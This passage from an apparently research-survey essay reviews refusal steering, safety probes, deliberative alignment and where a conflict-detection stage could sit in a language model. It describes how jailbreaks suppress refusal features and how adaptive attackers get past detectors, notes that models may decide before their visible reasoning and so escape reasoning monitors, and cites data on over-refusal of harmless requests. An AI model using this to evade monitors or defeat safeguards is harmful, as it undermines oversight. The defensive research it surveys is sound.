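*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a correction that depends on the activity. Training keeps the correction close to zero for harmless requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that the activity has two coordinates and harmless requests vary only along the first. If the correction is λ times the second coordinate times *r*, where *r* is the refusal vector and λ sets the strength, a harmless request at (5, 0) gets no correction, while a harmful one at (5, 3) gets a correction of 3λ*r*. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one would still get some correction.

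According to *ALTSTEER*, AdaSteer uses both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction to set how strongly it steers the model. This is close to what a monitor for blocked links would need, because a method that uses both directions could respond when harm is high and refusal is low. ALTSTEER itself steers the model first towards refusing and then towards a safe alternative.

Good detection does not guarantee that steering will work. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes that predict when a model is about to state a falsehood. Steering based on these probes did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output predicted falsehoods at least as well as the probe did. The probe's main advantage was that it could make its prediction before the model wrote anything.

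Refusal may also be difficult to restore because it depends on many features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) studied features that support refusal in five models. Under one type of jailbreak, these features weakened only when other features suppressed them more strongly, and strengthening the suppressing features was enough to turn refusals into compliance. But restoring any single feature that supports refusal rarely brought the refusal back. Control would therefore have to act on many features, or on a direction they share.

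Deployed products have mostly avoided steering. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user can see the switch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Anthropic planned a hidden safeguard to keep the model from helping to develop frontier models, and that this safeguard might have used steering vectors. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours, then changed its system card to say that this safeguard would also switch to an Opus model. A hidden intervention is harder for a legitimate user to notice and challenge.

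Training can instead build the response into the model. Derya and Sunar describe Circuit Breakers, which train a model to redirect harmful representations before they can produce harmful text. The changed weights cause this redirection without a separate decision about whether to intervene.

Other training aims to help a model recover after it has failed to refuse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) sometimes removed the refusal direction while training a model to refuse, so the model had to learn to rebuild its refusal without it, as it might have to during a jailbreak. Developers could also train a model on replies that begin to comply and then refuse, which would address late recognition more directly. Neither approach requires a conflict signal, but both could make a model respond better to one.

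### Reasoning about a policy before answering

A model that reasons before it answers has more chance to notice a problem and change its planned response. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a training method that teaches reasoning models the text of safety policies. The models learn to identify the relevant policy, reason about how it applies to the request and then write the answer. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models.

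Placing the full policy in every prompt would be simpler, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that this makes the context long and replies slow, and the model might still overlook the relevant rule. Deliberative alignment puts the policy in the model's weights, so the only extra computation left is the reasoning itself. The paper also studies how a stronger model can teach this reasoning to a weaker one.

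Several later methods follow the same pattern. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SafeChain and STAR-1, which train models on examples of safety reasoning followed by clear refusals. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites work that mixes refusal examples with math problems to reduce unnecessary refusals.

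By applying a policy, such reasoning could in principle identify the right response, which a conflict signal alone cannot do. But the model may have settled on a response before it starts to reason. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The first word alone predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal activity.

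The researchers also cut the reasoning short at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of refusals, they measured how much the outcome varied as:

variation = 4q(1 − q)

The score is 1 if half of the eight answers are refusals, 0.44 if seven are, and 0 if all are. Random coin flips would give an average of 0.875. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, so most of the decision had happened by then, although some deliberation could have taken place within that first fifth.

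Turning reasoning on left the usual response unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed responses, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. About 74% of the passages that appeared to change direction came when the outcome was already nearly fixed. Ri and colleagues also found that existing methods for improving safety reasoning mostly increased refusals of harmless requests rather than deliberation.

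Written reasoning still has some influence, as the steering experiments by Yang and colleagues showed. But a model can make a decision before it starts reasoning, and the reasoning can then carry that decision forward. This suggests that a detection stage should check for conflict before the reasoning begins and, if the score is high, make the model consider both responses before choosing one. Without that requirement, more computation might just produce a longer justification, even though larger models did better on the Stroop tests.

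### Where could the stage sit?

The best position depends on when the conflict appears and what kind of control should follow.

| Position | What it can use | Failures it could catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the pass over the prompt | Activity before the first word | Response competition and blocked links | Misses harm that becomes clear only in the reply |
| Between tokens | Activity and text produced so far | Late recognition as well | The user may already have seen part of the answer |
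| In reasoning before the answer | An explicit policy and a restated request | Some missed recognition, if the reasoning reveals the harm | Slower, and may follow a decision already made |

A conflict-detection stage within the first pass takes the least compute and can act before the model commits to a response. It would have to come after the middle layers, where information about harm and conflict becomes readable, and leave enough later layers for steering to take effect.

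A stage between tokens could use signals that come too late to change the reply on their own, such as the harm and refusal signals that Chua and colleagues saw return during some replies. Steering may be too weak by then, as in Kwon's prefill experiments, but stopping the reply and starting again would remove the unfinished sentence that steering has to overcome. The system could hold back a few tokens so that users don't see harmful text before the reply is stopped, though this would add a short delay.

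A practical system would probably combine these positions. A probe could score the prompt and every token of the reply, and trigger reasoning or a second model's judgement only when the score is high. Most users would then get their answers without the extra delay.

### Objections to a detection stage

Attackers who know how a defence works can often adapt their prompts to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues this about jailbreak defences generally, and Derya and Sunar found it to be true of JBShield. A detector can still make attacks harder. Derya and Sunar built a new one that checks whether refusal-related activity is consistent across layers, and the best attack they designed against it succeeded only 7% of the time. Adding a conflict score to a harm score might also make attacks harder if attackers had trouble hiding both, but researchers would have to test this against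 attackers who know about both scores.

False alarms may be a bigger problem in everyday use. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on pairs of one harmful and one harmless request with the same topic and similar wording. A pair might contain a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorized investigation and a request to deploy it. On the kind of data used in training, AUROC was at least 0.996 in all five models. On 70 matched pairs, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

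The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the harmless one. In an invented example, the harmful and harmless requests score 3 and 2 in one pair and 6 and 5 in another. Both rankings are correct, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless request that scores 5. Even with new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the average error was still 23% to 33%.

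Schwarz used only 200 requests to train each probe, and training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models where he tried it, so better data can solve part of the problem. Sending flagged requests to a second model instead of refusing them also reduces the harm from false alarms. A conflict detector would face the same difficulty, because a legitimate request about a dangerous topic may strongly activate both refusal and compliance. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would separate these pairs better than a harm probe does.

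A detector can also go out of date when the model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that an update can change how often an old probe raises false alarms, even if the probe still ranks requests well. Checking only the ranking would have missed most of the harmful updates, but testing the threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. Training can also change which components carry refusal, so developers would need to recheck a conflict detector, including the balance between its two measurements, after every update.

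Another objection is that a conflict signal shows that control may be needed, but not which response is right. A system that always refused when conflict was high would refuse every difficult but harmless request. In the Stroop task, the instruction determines the right response, and in the experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt specified which source to trust. For refusals, a safety policy would have to provide that guidance. A high conflict score could trigger a check against the policy, but the judgement would still depend on how well the model or a second classifier interpreted the request.

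A stage that reads a model's written reasoning has a further weakness, because the model may reach its decision without writing it down. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable before any visible reasoning, so this is already a concern. A monitor could instead read the model's internal activity, as their probe did, but the probe predicted only which response the model would give. To detect conflict in unwritten reasoning, a monitor would also have to measure the competing response.
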